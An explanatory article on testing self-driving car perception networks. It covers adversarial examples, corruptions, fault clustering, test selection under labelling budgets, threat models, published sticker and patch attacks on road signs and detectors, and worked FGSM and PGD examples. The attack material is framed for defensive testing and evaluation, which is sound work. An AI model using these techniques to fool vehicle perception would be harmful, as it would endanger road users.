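# Adversarial robustness and fault-revealing test selection for perception in autonomous driving

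## How self-driving cars perceive the road, and what it means to test that

A self-driving car uses neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples, to turn the output of its cameras and other sensors into a description of the road, including where the lanes run, which signs apply, and how far away the nearest pedestrian is. These networks handle most ordinary scenes well, but they can fail after a change that a human driver would easily ignore, such as a few stickers on a stop sign or a low sun behind a cyclist. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep giving the right output when someone alters its input on purpose. Fault-revealing test selection means choosing, from a very large set of possible tests, the ones most likely to expose a weakness. Engineers need both because they can record or generate far more test scenes than they can check.

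### From a camera frame to the brakes

The traditional design splits driving into modules, which *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) lists as perception, prediction, planning and control. A camera frame might show a pedestrian waiting at the kerb forty metres ahead. The software receives this frame as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values, along with frames from the car's other cameras, of which there may be six to eight (Hu, Liu and colleagues, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, 2025).

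A detection network puts a box around the pedestrian and attaches a label. Many cars combine the camera with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and with radar, which measures speed and works through fog and heavy rain. The robotaxi company Waymo uses all three. A tracker then matches the new box with boxes from earlier frames, so that the system treats the separate detections as one person with a position and a walking speed. The prediction module estimates where that person may go over the next few seconds. The planner chooses a path for the car, often as a list of waypoints, and the controller converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

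Errors pass down this chain, and Hu and colleagues warn that later stages can amplify noise in perception. If the detector misses the pedestrian in one frame, the tracker can often use the previous frame to fill the gap, but if the miss lasts two seconds, the planner may treat the kerb as empty.

End-to-end models replace the chain with a single network that maps sensor data to a trajectory or to steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that build them. Vision-language-action models start from a large model that handles both text and images, so the car can follow instructions in words or explain a manoeuvre. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes vision-language models as too slow for real-time control, so Waymo pairs one with a faster network that fuses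 the sensor data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead, with the lanes around it clear. The fast network may find free space to drive through, while the language model can prompt the car to turn round.

How a tester can check perception depends on whether the model outputs the objects it detects. Some end-to-end models skip that step, according to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), while others learn object detection, segmentation and depth estimation as side tasks. The two designs can overlap. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* gives the example of EMMA, a Waymo research model that maps raw camera data to both trajectories and detected objects. A tester can compare detected objects with the correct ones, but if a model outputs only a trajectory,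 the tester has to judge perception indirectly from the driving, and the same scene usually has several acceptable trajectories.

### What a perception network outputs

The simplest perception network is a classifier, which assigns one label to a whole image: this crop shows a stop sign. Its last layer produces a raw score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

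pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Suppose the raw scores are 4 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "pole". Softmax converts these to 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network's answer is "pedestrian", and engineers call the top figure, 0.84, its confidence.

An object detector gives each object in an image a box as well as a label and a score. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel, as Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) explain in their Hyundai case study, *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*. A detector can go wrong in more ways than a classifier. It can miss an object, report one that is not there, mislabel a real one or put the box in the wrong place. Testers usually count a box as correctly placed if it overlaps the correct box by a minimum amount, so the number of errors depends partly on the minimum they choose.

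A network can be highly confident and still wrong. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an altered picture that any person would call an ostrich but that a network can label a panda with 99% confidence. This happens partly because softmax divides a total of 1 among the classes the network was trained on, so a network with no class for shopping trolleys must score one in the road as some mixture of classes such as pedestrian, cyclist and pole. A detector can also miss a pedestrian entirely, in which case there may be no box and therefore no low score to flag the error.

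### Adversarial examples and corruptions

Let f be a network and x an input with true label y, which the network gets right. A changed input x′ is an adversarial example if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) ≠ y, and the true label of x′ is still y.

The double bars measure the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) caps it. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes the usual versions. The "infinity norm" limits the largest change to any single value, so if ε = 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, every pixel may change by up to 8 steps. Other norms add up the changes across the whole image. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit. Engineers report the outcome as robust accuracy, the share of inputs a network still gets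 right under an attack of a given type and strength. This figure means little unless the norm and ε are reported with it.

Researchers have no formula to check that the true label stays the same, so they keep ε small and assume that a person would still read the image correctly. Attacks on real objects show why this condition matters more than the limit on ε. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an attack in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs. The stickers change some pixels by far more than any small ε, but a driver still recognises the sign, so it remains an adversarial example in the sense that matters on the road. NIST adds that object detectors are harder to fool this way than classifiers, because the attack must succeed across many boxes at different scales and keep working as distance, angle and light change.

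A corruption is a degradation that nobody planned, such as fog, motion blur, glare or sensor noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as the average probability that the network is right, E[P(f(c(x)) = y)], where each corruption c is drawn according to how often it occurs. Adversarial robustness is instead a minimum, the network's performance under the most damaging change within the cap. Mud on a sign and a sticker on a sign could produce the same pixels, but mud lands at random, while an attacker tries many stickers and keeps the one that works. The success of an attack therefore doesn't show how often the network fails in ordinary traffic.

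Benchmarks only approximate average performance in real conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark applies fifteen types of corruption at five levels of severity to ordinary photographs. Its summary score weights all fifteen types equally, although the frequency of real fog and glare varies by city. For driving, *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses KITTI-C, a benchmark with 27 synthetic corruptions of camera and LiDAR data. It also tests on real fog, with visibility between 20 and 100 metres, from a dataset collected over more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe.

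### Failures and faults

A failure is one wrong output on one input, while a fault is the underlying cause in the network, which many failures may share. For example, a detector might miss fifty pedestrians in a week of recordings, all of them walking with a low sun behind them. If the training data held hardly any backlit pedestrians, those fifty failures may come from only one fault, and a few hundred new training images may fix nearly all of them. A second detector that misses twenty pedestrians, some in the rain, some behind parked vans and some in wheelchairs, has fewer failures but probably more faults.

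Terms such as "fault" come from ordinary software, where a wrong output points to a bug that someone can find in the code. They fit neural networks badly. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that nobody expects a trained network to be right every time, so a misclassification does not by itself prove that there is a bug. Some researchers therefore reserve "fault" for a shortcoming caused by a human mistake in development or training, a definition that *TopoMap* (2025) repeats. Work on test selection mostly takes the broader view of *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which calls a fault the root reason for mispredictions, whether or not a human mistake caused it.

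Researchers can't see faults directly, so they estimate the number of faults by grouping similar failures. *CAFD* (2026) uses a typical procedure, in which an existing image network converts each failing input into a list of features, one algorithm compresses each list, and another finds dense clusters among the compressed lists. Each cluster counts as one fault.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) introduced a sensible check on this assumption. It retrained the network on 85% of one cluster, then tested it on the remaining 15% and on all the other clusters. Zhang and colleagues repeated the check on networks that predict a steering angle from a road image. Accuracy rose by 87% on average within the cluster used for retraining and by 19% elsewhere. So the clusters capture real differences between faults, though the 19% suggests that their causes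 overlap. The number of "faults" found this way also depends on the features and the clustering algorithm, and *Black-Box Testing* treats the clusters as an approximation.

### Why testers have to choose

Recorded driving is plentiful. Waymo (2026) counts more than 270 million miles of fully autonomous driving up to the end of June 2026, and its cars add millions more each week. But to test whether the network was right about a recording, someone has to supply the correct answer, called the label. Byun and colleagues observe that if a program could reliably produce the labels, there would be no need for the network.

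Kim and colleagues estimated the cost of labelling images for segmentation, the most expensive kind of image labelling. They used a public price of 0.87 dollars for each segment outlined by one worker. Road images in their data had five to ten segments each, and they assumed three workers per image to guard against mistakes. At 24 frames a second, labelling one second of video would cost about 300 to 600 dollars, and an hour would cost one to two million. No company labels every frame, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and boxes are cheaper than outlines. Companies including Waymo now also use automatic labelling. But automatic labels come from a model, and if that model makes the same mistake as the network under test, the test won't reveal it.

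Simulation avoids the labelling problem because the program that places a pedestrian in the scene already has the pedestrian's position. But simulation takes a lot of computing time. Waymo reports tens of billions of simulated miles, but its largest models are too big to use for simulating and evaluating even hundreds of millions of miles, so it trains smaller models to use in their place.

Testers therefore start with a candidate pool (all the inputs available for testing, most of them unlabelled) and a labelling budget (the number of inputs that people can afford to label). Test selection means choosing a subset of the pool to label or run. Test prioritisation means ordering the pool so that failures come early. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) points out that an ordering also gives a selection for any budget, since testers can take inputs from the top until the budget is used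 up. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reserves "selection" for choosing retraining data, and in *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, Hu, Guo and colleagues counted 14 names across 46 papers for the search for wrong predictions.

*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a fixed labelling budget with a stopping rule. If each label costs c and each discovered fault is worth v, labelling stops when the estimated rate of new faults per label drops below c/v. For example, if a label costs 2 dollars and a fault is worth 100, the tester stops once fewer than one label in fifty is estimated to reveal a new fault. In the paper's experiments, 9–31% of the labelling budget was enough to find 65–84% of the faults. In driving, v is hard to set because a fault that makes the system miss pedestrians is worth far more than one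 that makes it confuse two kinds of lorry.

### Three purposes, and the tests they call for

A labelled test set can help find failures, estimate the failure rate or guide retraining. Zhang and colleagues write each purpose as a different optimisation problem under the same budget. Finding failures means choosing the inputs on which the network does worst. Estimating the failure rate means choosing inputs on which its accuracy is closest to its accuracy on the whole pool. Guiding retraining means choosing the inputs that, once labelled and added to the training data, most improve the network on the remaining inputs.

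A test set chosen to reveal failures can greatly overstate how often a network fails. Suppose a pool holds 100,000 frames and the network fails on 1% of them. A tester who labels 1,000 frames at random will find about ten failures and can estimate the failure rate at roughly 1%, give or take 0.6 percentage points. Another tester, using a good ranking method, might find 600 failures in 1,000 labels, which would be much more useful to a repair team. But the 60% failure rate in this second set depends on the ranking method as much as on the network.

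Zhang and colleagues found the same conflict when they compared 15 selection methods on budgets of 50 to 200 labels. In the steering task, the best method for finding failures favoured images that activate many of the network's neurons. It found 66 mispredictions on average, against 38 for random choice, but its estimate of accuracy was off by 20 points, the worst of all the methods. Random choice was off by 1.6. Retraining helped most with images chosen by a different method, which picks representative images from clusters. In the classification tasks, which involved handwritten digits, film reviews and Android apps, about 105 of every 125 inputs chosen by the best failure-finding method were failures. That method misjudged accuracy by 73 points, and networks retrained on its choices performed slightly worse on average than before.

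## Why perception failures matter so much in driving, and which threats to test

If a photo app labels a dog as a cat, the user can correct the label and no harm is done. Attacks on a self-driving car's perception network look more serious for four reasons. The car has only seconds to act. In a driverless car, nobody at the wheel can overrule the network. Anyone can reach the signs and road surfaces that the car relies on. And a fleet may run the same network, so an input that fools one car may fool thousands. Each of these reasons has limits, which a tester needs to know to decide which failures are worth finding.

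### One second at 50 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. The car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. It travels 6.9 metres before braking and another 13.8 metres while braking (v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration). It stops after about 21 metres, 9 metres short of the pedestrian.

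If the network misses the pedestrian for one more second, the car travels another 13.9 metres at full speed. That leaves a distance d of only 9.2 metres for braking, and the car hits the pedestrian at

√(v² − 2ad) = √(13.9² − 2 × 7 × 9.2) ≈ 8 m/s,

or about 29 km/h. If the miss lasts half a second longer still, the impact speed rises to 46 km/h. A car that starts at 30 km/h, by contrast, can miss the pedestrian for the full extra second and still stop after about 17 metres.

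At 50 km/h the car can tolerate roughly two-thirds of a second of extra delay, which is 16 frames at 24 frames a second. A run of failures at a distance where the car could still have stopped therefore matters much more than the same number scattered over a recording. Such runs occur because neighbouring frames look alike, so whatever makes the network miss the pedestrian in one frame will often do so in the next, and a sticker or a low sun stays in view throughout. If each frame had an independent 10% chance of failure, 16 misses in a row would almost never happen.

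### How far the argument holds

A person supervising the car has the same few seconds to notice an error and correct it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which a patch on the road could make a car with automated lane centring leave its lane within a driver's reaction time. Other errors, such as misreading a speed limit of 50 as 80, are less urgent because the car has to accelerate before the mistake becomes dangerous, and a driver may notice.

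A robotaxi has no driver to notice a perception error, but other parts of the car may catch it. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars on Waymo's sixth-generation system, compared with 8 to 11 cameras and no LiDAR on a Tesla. If the cameras miss a pedestrian, LiDAR may still detect one. How much this helps depends on how the software combines the sensors. Software that keeps each sensor's detections separate until a late stage can compare them, but if it merges the data earlier, a disturbance in one sensor can spread into the combined data.

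Many cars also have automatic emergency braking, which acts when a collision is close. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) observes that most studies of attacks leave out such mechanisms. The attack success rates in these studies may therefore overstate the danger to the car as a whole. Attacks that hide an object from a detector more than 70% of the time can still fail to change how the car drives.

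Open access to the road is the hardest of the four points to dispute. But an attacker who can reach a sign may not have access to the software that reads it, and would then have to guess how the network will respond. Anything left on a sign also stays in public view. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which develops sign attacks, concedes that a patch is hard to keep unnoticed for long.

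Waymo's recalls illustrate the risk of shared software. In June 2026 the company recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after its cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. These failures may have been caused by planning rather than perception, but a fault in a shared perception network would also reach every car.

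A repair to shared software also reaches every car that runs it. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Waymo handled the November recall with a software update and kept the cars in service, though it had suspended freeway driving by then. Waymo needed a second recall over closed lanes within five months, which suggests that the first repair was incomplete.

### Writing a threat model

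A threat model describes the goals, knowledge and access of the attacker that a test is meant to represent, and the harm that could follow. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, argues that researchers need a threat model before they can claim that an adversarial example has security consequences.

The attacker's goal determines which errors matter. An attacker who wants a crash at a particular junction might try to hide its stop sign, while one who wants to block traffic would get more from a phantom obstacle, which could stop one car after another.

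A white-box attacker knows the network's design and internal values, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Yan and Yin divide black-box attacks by whether the network returns confidence scores or only a final answer. An attacker can also prepare an example on a different network and hope that it transfers to the car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, consider transfer the most realistic threat to commercial cars because manufacturers keep their software secret. A manufacturer can test its own network against both white-box and black-box attacks. The white-box test is more cautious because it also covers an attacker who has stolen the software or worked out how it behaves.

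Access means the part of the scene or the car that the attacker can change. Gupta and Passerone's survey includes examples of all the main routes:

| Where the attacker acts | Example from research | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign | Reflective patches that only headlights activate | Wrong sign |
| Road surface | Patterns that resemble dirt | Wrong lane position |
| Another vehicle | A printed patch on the bonnet | Missed vehicle |
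| Light | A fake pedestrian on an electronic display | Phantom object |
| Sensor | Laser pulses aimed at the LiDAR | Phantom object or wrong distance |

Gupta and Passerone rate camera attacks as the easiest, since a printed patch may be enough. LiDAR attacks need a calibrated laser, and radar attacks need radio equipment. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes another attack, which places a dotted sticker on the camera itself. This requires access to the car but no changes to the signs and other objects around it.

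The harm depends on the type of error, the speed and the traffic. A missed pedestrian leads to the late braking in the example above. A phantom object can make the car brake for no reason, which is most dangerous when another vehicle is close behind. A wrong distance can be nearly as bad as a miss. Suppose the car in the example places the pedestrian at 40 metres instead of 30, and keeps overestimating by 10 metres as it approaches. It could then plan to brake at a gentle 2.9 m/s² and would hit the pedestrian at more than 27 km/h. Misreading a stop sign is most dangerous at a busy junction, and misreading a speed limit is most dangerous on streets where children cross.

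A tester can now write down a specific threat. For example, an attacker who knows nothing about the software puts stickers on the stop sign at one junction, where cars arrive at up to 50 km/h in daylight. The attack succeeds if a car still hasn't recognised the sign 21 metres before the line, the last point at which it can stop in time, so a single misreading at 5 metres wouldn't count. The tester therefore needs to collect images from beyond 21 metres, at the angles from which cars approach, and check whether the network keeps missing the sign until the car reaches that point.

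Gupta and Passerone's threat model also covers attackers who tamper with the training data or the network itself. A manufacturer has to guard against them mainly by securing its data and software. The threat model also includes fog and darkness as conditions that can strengthen or mask an attack, so the tester should try the stickers in different weather and lighting.

### The early attacks on traffic signs

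Much of the early work on physical attacks used traffic signs. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, trained one classifier on 17 common types of American sign and another on German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones. The two classifiers were 91% and 95.7% accurate on ordinary test images. The researchers then computed patterns meant to make the classifiers label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They applied some of these patterns to a real stop sign as black and white stickers, designed to pass for graffiti or abstract art.

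They photographed the altered signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 1.5 and 12 metres away. They also filmed the signs with a smartphone while driving towards them from about 76 metres away, at up to 32 km/h, and tested every tenth frame. An attack counted as a success only if the network produced the intended wrong label and had correctly classified an unaltered sign from the same position.

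A poster covering the whole stop sign fooled the first network in every photograph and every frame tested from the moving car. The abstract stickers fooled it in every photograph and 84.8% of frames, and the graffiti version fooled it in two-thirds of the photographs. The abstract stickers fooled the second network in 80% of photographs and 87.5% of frames.

These results were strong evidence against other researchers' claim that changes of distance and angle would defeat physical attacks, but they are weaker evidence about cars. The researchers had full knowledge of both networks and cut the sign out of each image by hand, so no detector had to find it. When they cropped the images partly at random, the first network still misread the sign 90% of the time on average, but it gave the intended speed limit only 70% of the time. Its confidence in the wrong answer ranged from 37% to 79% in the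 photographs of the abstract stickers, so a system that ignored low-confidence readings would have rejected some of them. The researchers also took the photographs from very close range. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 21 metres to stop, so even a correct reading at 12 metres would come too late.

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not fool detectors. Eykholt and colleagues then developed an improved version and reported that it fooled YOLO, a widely used detector.

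In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at the car-electronics company Harman moved the test to a commercial car whose software they could not inspect. They used their own network to produce about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs, then tried the signs indoors on a second network. They kept about 100 that fooled the second network from more than 90% of viewing positions, and picked a smaller set by hand to print at full size. They then drove laps of a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded which speed limits the car's sign reader reported.

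About 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The team counted a sign as successful if it made the system report the intended false limit. It also counted signs that unexpectedly froze the system for about a minute, but not signs that the system ignored.

The team had discarded more than nine-tenths of its candidates before measuring the 40%, so that figure doesn't estimate how often an altered sign would fool the car. The experiment shows that someone without access to a car's software could fool its sign reader repeatedly, but it didn't test whether the car would then drive at the wrong speed.

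Attacks succeeded much less often in later tests on more cars. Wang and colleagues tested four commercial car models against published attacks that hide stop signs and 25 mph signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and source network, 28 had no effect, although some attacks were 100% reliable against particular functions. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. An attack can therefore work reliably on one manufacturer's cars but not on another's, so a threat model has to specify the system under test.

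Newer attacks still often succeed against research networks. Ji and colleagues report success rates of up to 90% with patches that follow the edges of a sign, where drivers are less likely to notice them. But there is still little evidence from real roads. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on perception, found only 15 papers that included real-world testing and few studies that attacked several sensors at once.

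### Attackers or ordinary rare conditions

Critics argue that this research prepares for an attacker that cars are unlikely to encounter. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) compares a subtly altered stop sign with one that somebody has knocked over. The altered sign takes expertise to make and may not work on a real car, whereas anyone can knock a sign over, and doing so works in any light and from any angle.

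Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs, since the wind blows some down and some junctions lack a sign they should have. Detectors also miss some ordinary stop signs, so the control system needs to stay safe when that happens. If it does, protection against subtle adversarial patterns may add little, and it could do harm if it made the network worse at reading ordinary signs.

Events on public roads give this view a good deal of support. In Denver, a man has stopped Waymo cars, trapped them with traffic cones and thrown eggs at them. Stumpf reports about 30 incidents since September 2026 (*Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). According to Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, the cones work because the cars treat them as marking a closed area. A car can therefore get stuck even when its perception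 is entirely correct.

The failures behind Waymo's freeway recalls occurred without an attacker. So did two well-known crashes that Gupta and Passerone mention: a fatal one in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot, and one in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car struck a pedestrian.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a malicious attack with an adversarial pattern on a car on a public road. In 2019 Steve Povolny, who led threat research at the security company McAfee, told Information Age there was no evidence of such attacks in the real world and that they were probably a decade away.

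A few attacks could have gone unrecognised, because a car that misreads one sign may leave little evidence of why, and an investigator could mistake a sticker for graffiti. But the Denver incidents became national news within three months, so frequent attacks with visible effects would probably have been reported.

Supporters of adversarial testing argue that it is useful even without attackers, because deliberately altered inputs can expose weaknesses that natural conditions also trigger. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier misidentified it as an 80 km/h sign. Low sun reflecting off a shop window might have the same effect. Other attacks use shadows or imitate rust and snow.

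Attacks can also help explain why detectors fail. One attack in the same survey disrupts detection by placing objects near a vehicle rather than on it, which suggests that the detectors rely too heavily on an object's surroundings. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* cites a similar weakness, in which moving one object around the background of an image sometimes makes a detector miss others, and recommends more work on natural changes of this kind.

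The reply is more convincing for some attacks than for others, and the mirror attack required someone to aim the mirror. A tester can use recorded driving to check whether a weakness also shows up without an attacker. Suppose a search finds that a diagonal shadow makes the network misread speed limits. The tester randomly picks 500 signs with diagonal shadows and 500 without from the candidate pool, and labels them all. If the network misreads 5% of the shadowed signs and 1% of the others, the search has probably found a fault that matters in ordinary traffic. If the two rates are about the same, the weakness may matter only when an attacker exploits it.

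On this evidence, testing should focus on changes that both nature and vandals can produce, such as shadows, glare and partly covered signs, because a fault found there matters whichever side is right. Printed patterns deserve a smaller share of the effort. They are still worth testing because they are cheap, one design may work on every car in a fleet, and they can mislead a car without human drivers noticing anything wrong, whereas drivers would notice a knocked-over sign. Tiny changes to individual pixels should get the lowest priority as a security threat, since an attacker who can alter images inside the car's computer has already broken into it and could probably do worse.

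## Building the pool of candidate tests

A tester who wants to know whether a network misreads shadowed speed limit signs needs images of such signs. Recorded drives will contain some, and the tester can produce others in a simulator, by adding fog or blur to existing images, or with an algorithm that searches for images the network gets wrong. Most candidate pools mix these sources, and a failure on an image from one source doesn't mean the same thing as a failure on an image from another.

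### Where candidate tests come from

Recorded drives are the most realistic source of candidate tests, because the light, the camera and the road users are real. They can reveal failures in situations that nobody thought to test, such as a cyclist towing a kayak. But they are a poor source of rare events. If a situation occurs once in 100,000 kilometres, a million kilometres of driving will contain about ten examples, and someone still has to find them in unlabelled footage.

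In a simulator, a tester can place a child behind a parked van and repeat the scene with the sun at twenty heights. Changing one condition at a time shows which one causes a failure, and the simulator labels the images automatically. But a network trained on camera images may also fail because simulated skin or tarmac looks slightly unrealistic, so the tester should try to reproduce important failures with real images.

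Synthetic corruptions start from a real image with a known label. Applying 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity turns one labelled frame into 75 tests and shows how quickly performance falls as conditions get worse. A simple fog filter that whitens the whole image evenly doesn't look much like real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a large benchmark of segmentation and detection networks, therefore also tests detectors on corruptions that take depth into account. It reports that synthetic corruptions are a usable substitute for real changes in conditions when testing segmentation.

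Test generators search for failures directly. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* surveys coverage-guided tools, which alter a set of starting images, keep the altered versions that make the network behave in new ways, and alter those again. Some generators change pixels. Others change the compressed description that a generative model turns into an image, so one small change may alter an object's pose or colour. This kind of search can expose a weakness in an afternoon that might not show up in years of recorded driving.

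### Two standard attacks

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL, shows for each pixel whether making it brighter would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses this information once, moving every pixel by the full permitted amount in the harmful direction:

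x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here sign(·) is +1 or −1 for each pixel value. Suppose a tiny classifier looks at four pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, and calculates the score

s(x) = x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − x₄ + 0.2.

A positive score means "pedestrian" and a negative one means "no pedestrian". For an image of a pedestrian with x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6), the score is 0.2, which is correct. Because the loss rises as the score falls, the attack darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others. With ε = 0.05, the new image is (0.45, 0.45, 0.25, 0.65) and the score is −0.15. The classifier now outputs "no pedestrian", although each pixel has changed by only 5% of the brightness range.

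The attack shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.05 × 7 = 0.35. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. In a linear classifier with 10,000 equally weighted pixels, the worst change moves the score 100 times as far as a typical random one, so random noise is a poor test of adversarial robustness.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each:

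xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

The symbol Π is a correction that brings every pixel back within ε of its original value and within the valid brightness range. With α = 0.02, the score in the example falls from 0.2 to 0.06, then to −0.08, and stops at −0.15 when the pixels reach the limit. PGD does no better than FGSM here because a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes from step to step, so PGD usually finds stronger attacks. Yan and Yin describe PGD as the standard gradient-based attack in practice.

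Small changes to an image can disable modern detectors almost completely. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attacked DETR, a detector built on a transformer. Transformers use attention to decide which parts of an image to combine. They measured DETR's mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, places boxes more accurately and raises fewer false alarms. On 5,000 everyday photographs, DETR scored 42.1. Random noise with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale reduced this only to 39.9, but ten steps of PGD with the same ε, aimed at the attention mechanism, reduced it to 0.97.

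A printed pattern has to keep working as the car moves, so an attack on a single image isn't enough. The optimiser places a draft of the pattern in many images, varies its size, angle and brightness at random, and adjusts it to work well on average across them. It also favours smooth patterns, since printers and cameras lose fine detail. Patterns still lose some strength when printed. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 printed patches meant to hide people from a detector, at distances of up to nine metres and under five levels of light. The attacks weakened with distance, as average precision for people rose from about 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres. They also weakened as the light got brighter. The tests didn't extend to 21 metres, the distance a car at 50 km/h needs to stop.

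### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still gets right under a particular attack. A network is robust on an image only if it gives the right answer for every permitted change, but an attack tries only a tiny fraction of them, so a better attack may succeed where this one failed. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, as long as the altered images keep their labels.

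Combining attacks gives a more accurate estimate of a network's robust accuracy. Suppose one attack fools a network on 40 of 100 images, and another fools it on 35, including 15 that the first attack missed. Used separately, the attacks give estimates of 60% and 65%. Together they fool the network on 55 images, so its robust accuracy is at most 45%.

Testing this way has sharply lowered published estimates of robustness. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) ran ten attacks on 22 segmentation networks trained to resist attack and kept the most damaging result for each image. The networks trained on an even mix of ordinary and attacked images from Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes, classified about 92% of pixels correctly in ordinary images but at most 0.04% under the combined attacks. Earlier evaluations had found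 that these training methods made networks robust. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) had likewise found that evaluations with existing attacks greatly overestimated the robustness of such networks.

Networks trained only on attacked images did better, with 48% to 70% of pixels correct under attack, though their accuracy on ordinary scenes fell to about 84%. Even these figures may overstate their robustness. Halmosi and colleagues found that attacks often succeed on small objects even when the network still labels large ones correctly, and these errors barely change pixel accuracy. A network could label the road and sky correctly but miss every distant pedestrian.

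A defence also needs testing against an attacker who knows how it works. One defence in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark smooths out areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they do in many adversarial patches. An attacker who knows this can make the patch smooth from the start, leaving the defence little to detect. Testing only with ordinary patches would make the defence look much stronger than it is. Zheng and colleagues built such adaptive attacks for the defences they compared and bypassed many of those defences.

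The defence PAD resisted attacks well. The researchers attribute this to its large, complex model, which makes gradient-based attacks hard to optimise. An attacker might find a method that doesn't need those gradients, so the result is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. PAD also takes about 30 seconds to process one image, which is too slow for a moving car.

### What recent benchmarks show

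Some of the most detailed recent results for driving concern LiDAR. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink et al., 2026) tests four detectors on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Waymo's. The attacks edit the cloud of points that the sensor records, for example by shifting or adding points. The table gives the results for cars on nuScenes. Its last two columns show the fall in average precision relative to each detector's score on unaltered data.

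| Detector | mAP on unaltered data, all classes | Fall when points shift | Fall when the attack adds points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 58.0 | 65.5% | 3.9% |
| FocalFormer3D | 70.5 | 38.9% | 7.8% |
| PillarNeSt | 66.9 | 20.2% | 32.2% |
| PointPillars | 35.9 | 10.0% | 85.4% |

CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D divide space into small blocks and rely on fine detail, so shifted points hurt them most. PillarNeSt and PointPillars divide it into vertical columns, which blurs small shifts, but an added point can distort a whole column. Testing only with shifted points would therefore rank the detectors in almost the reverse order of testing only with added points.

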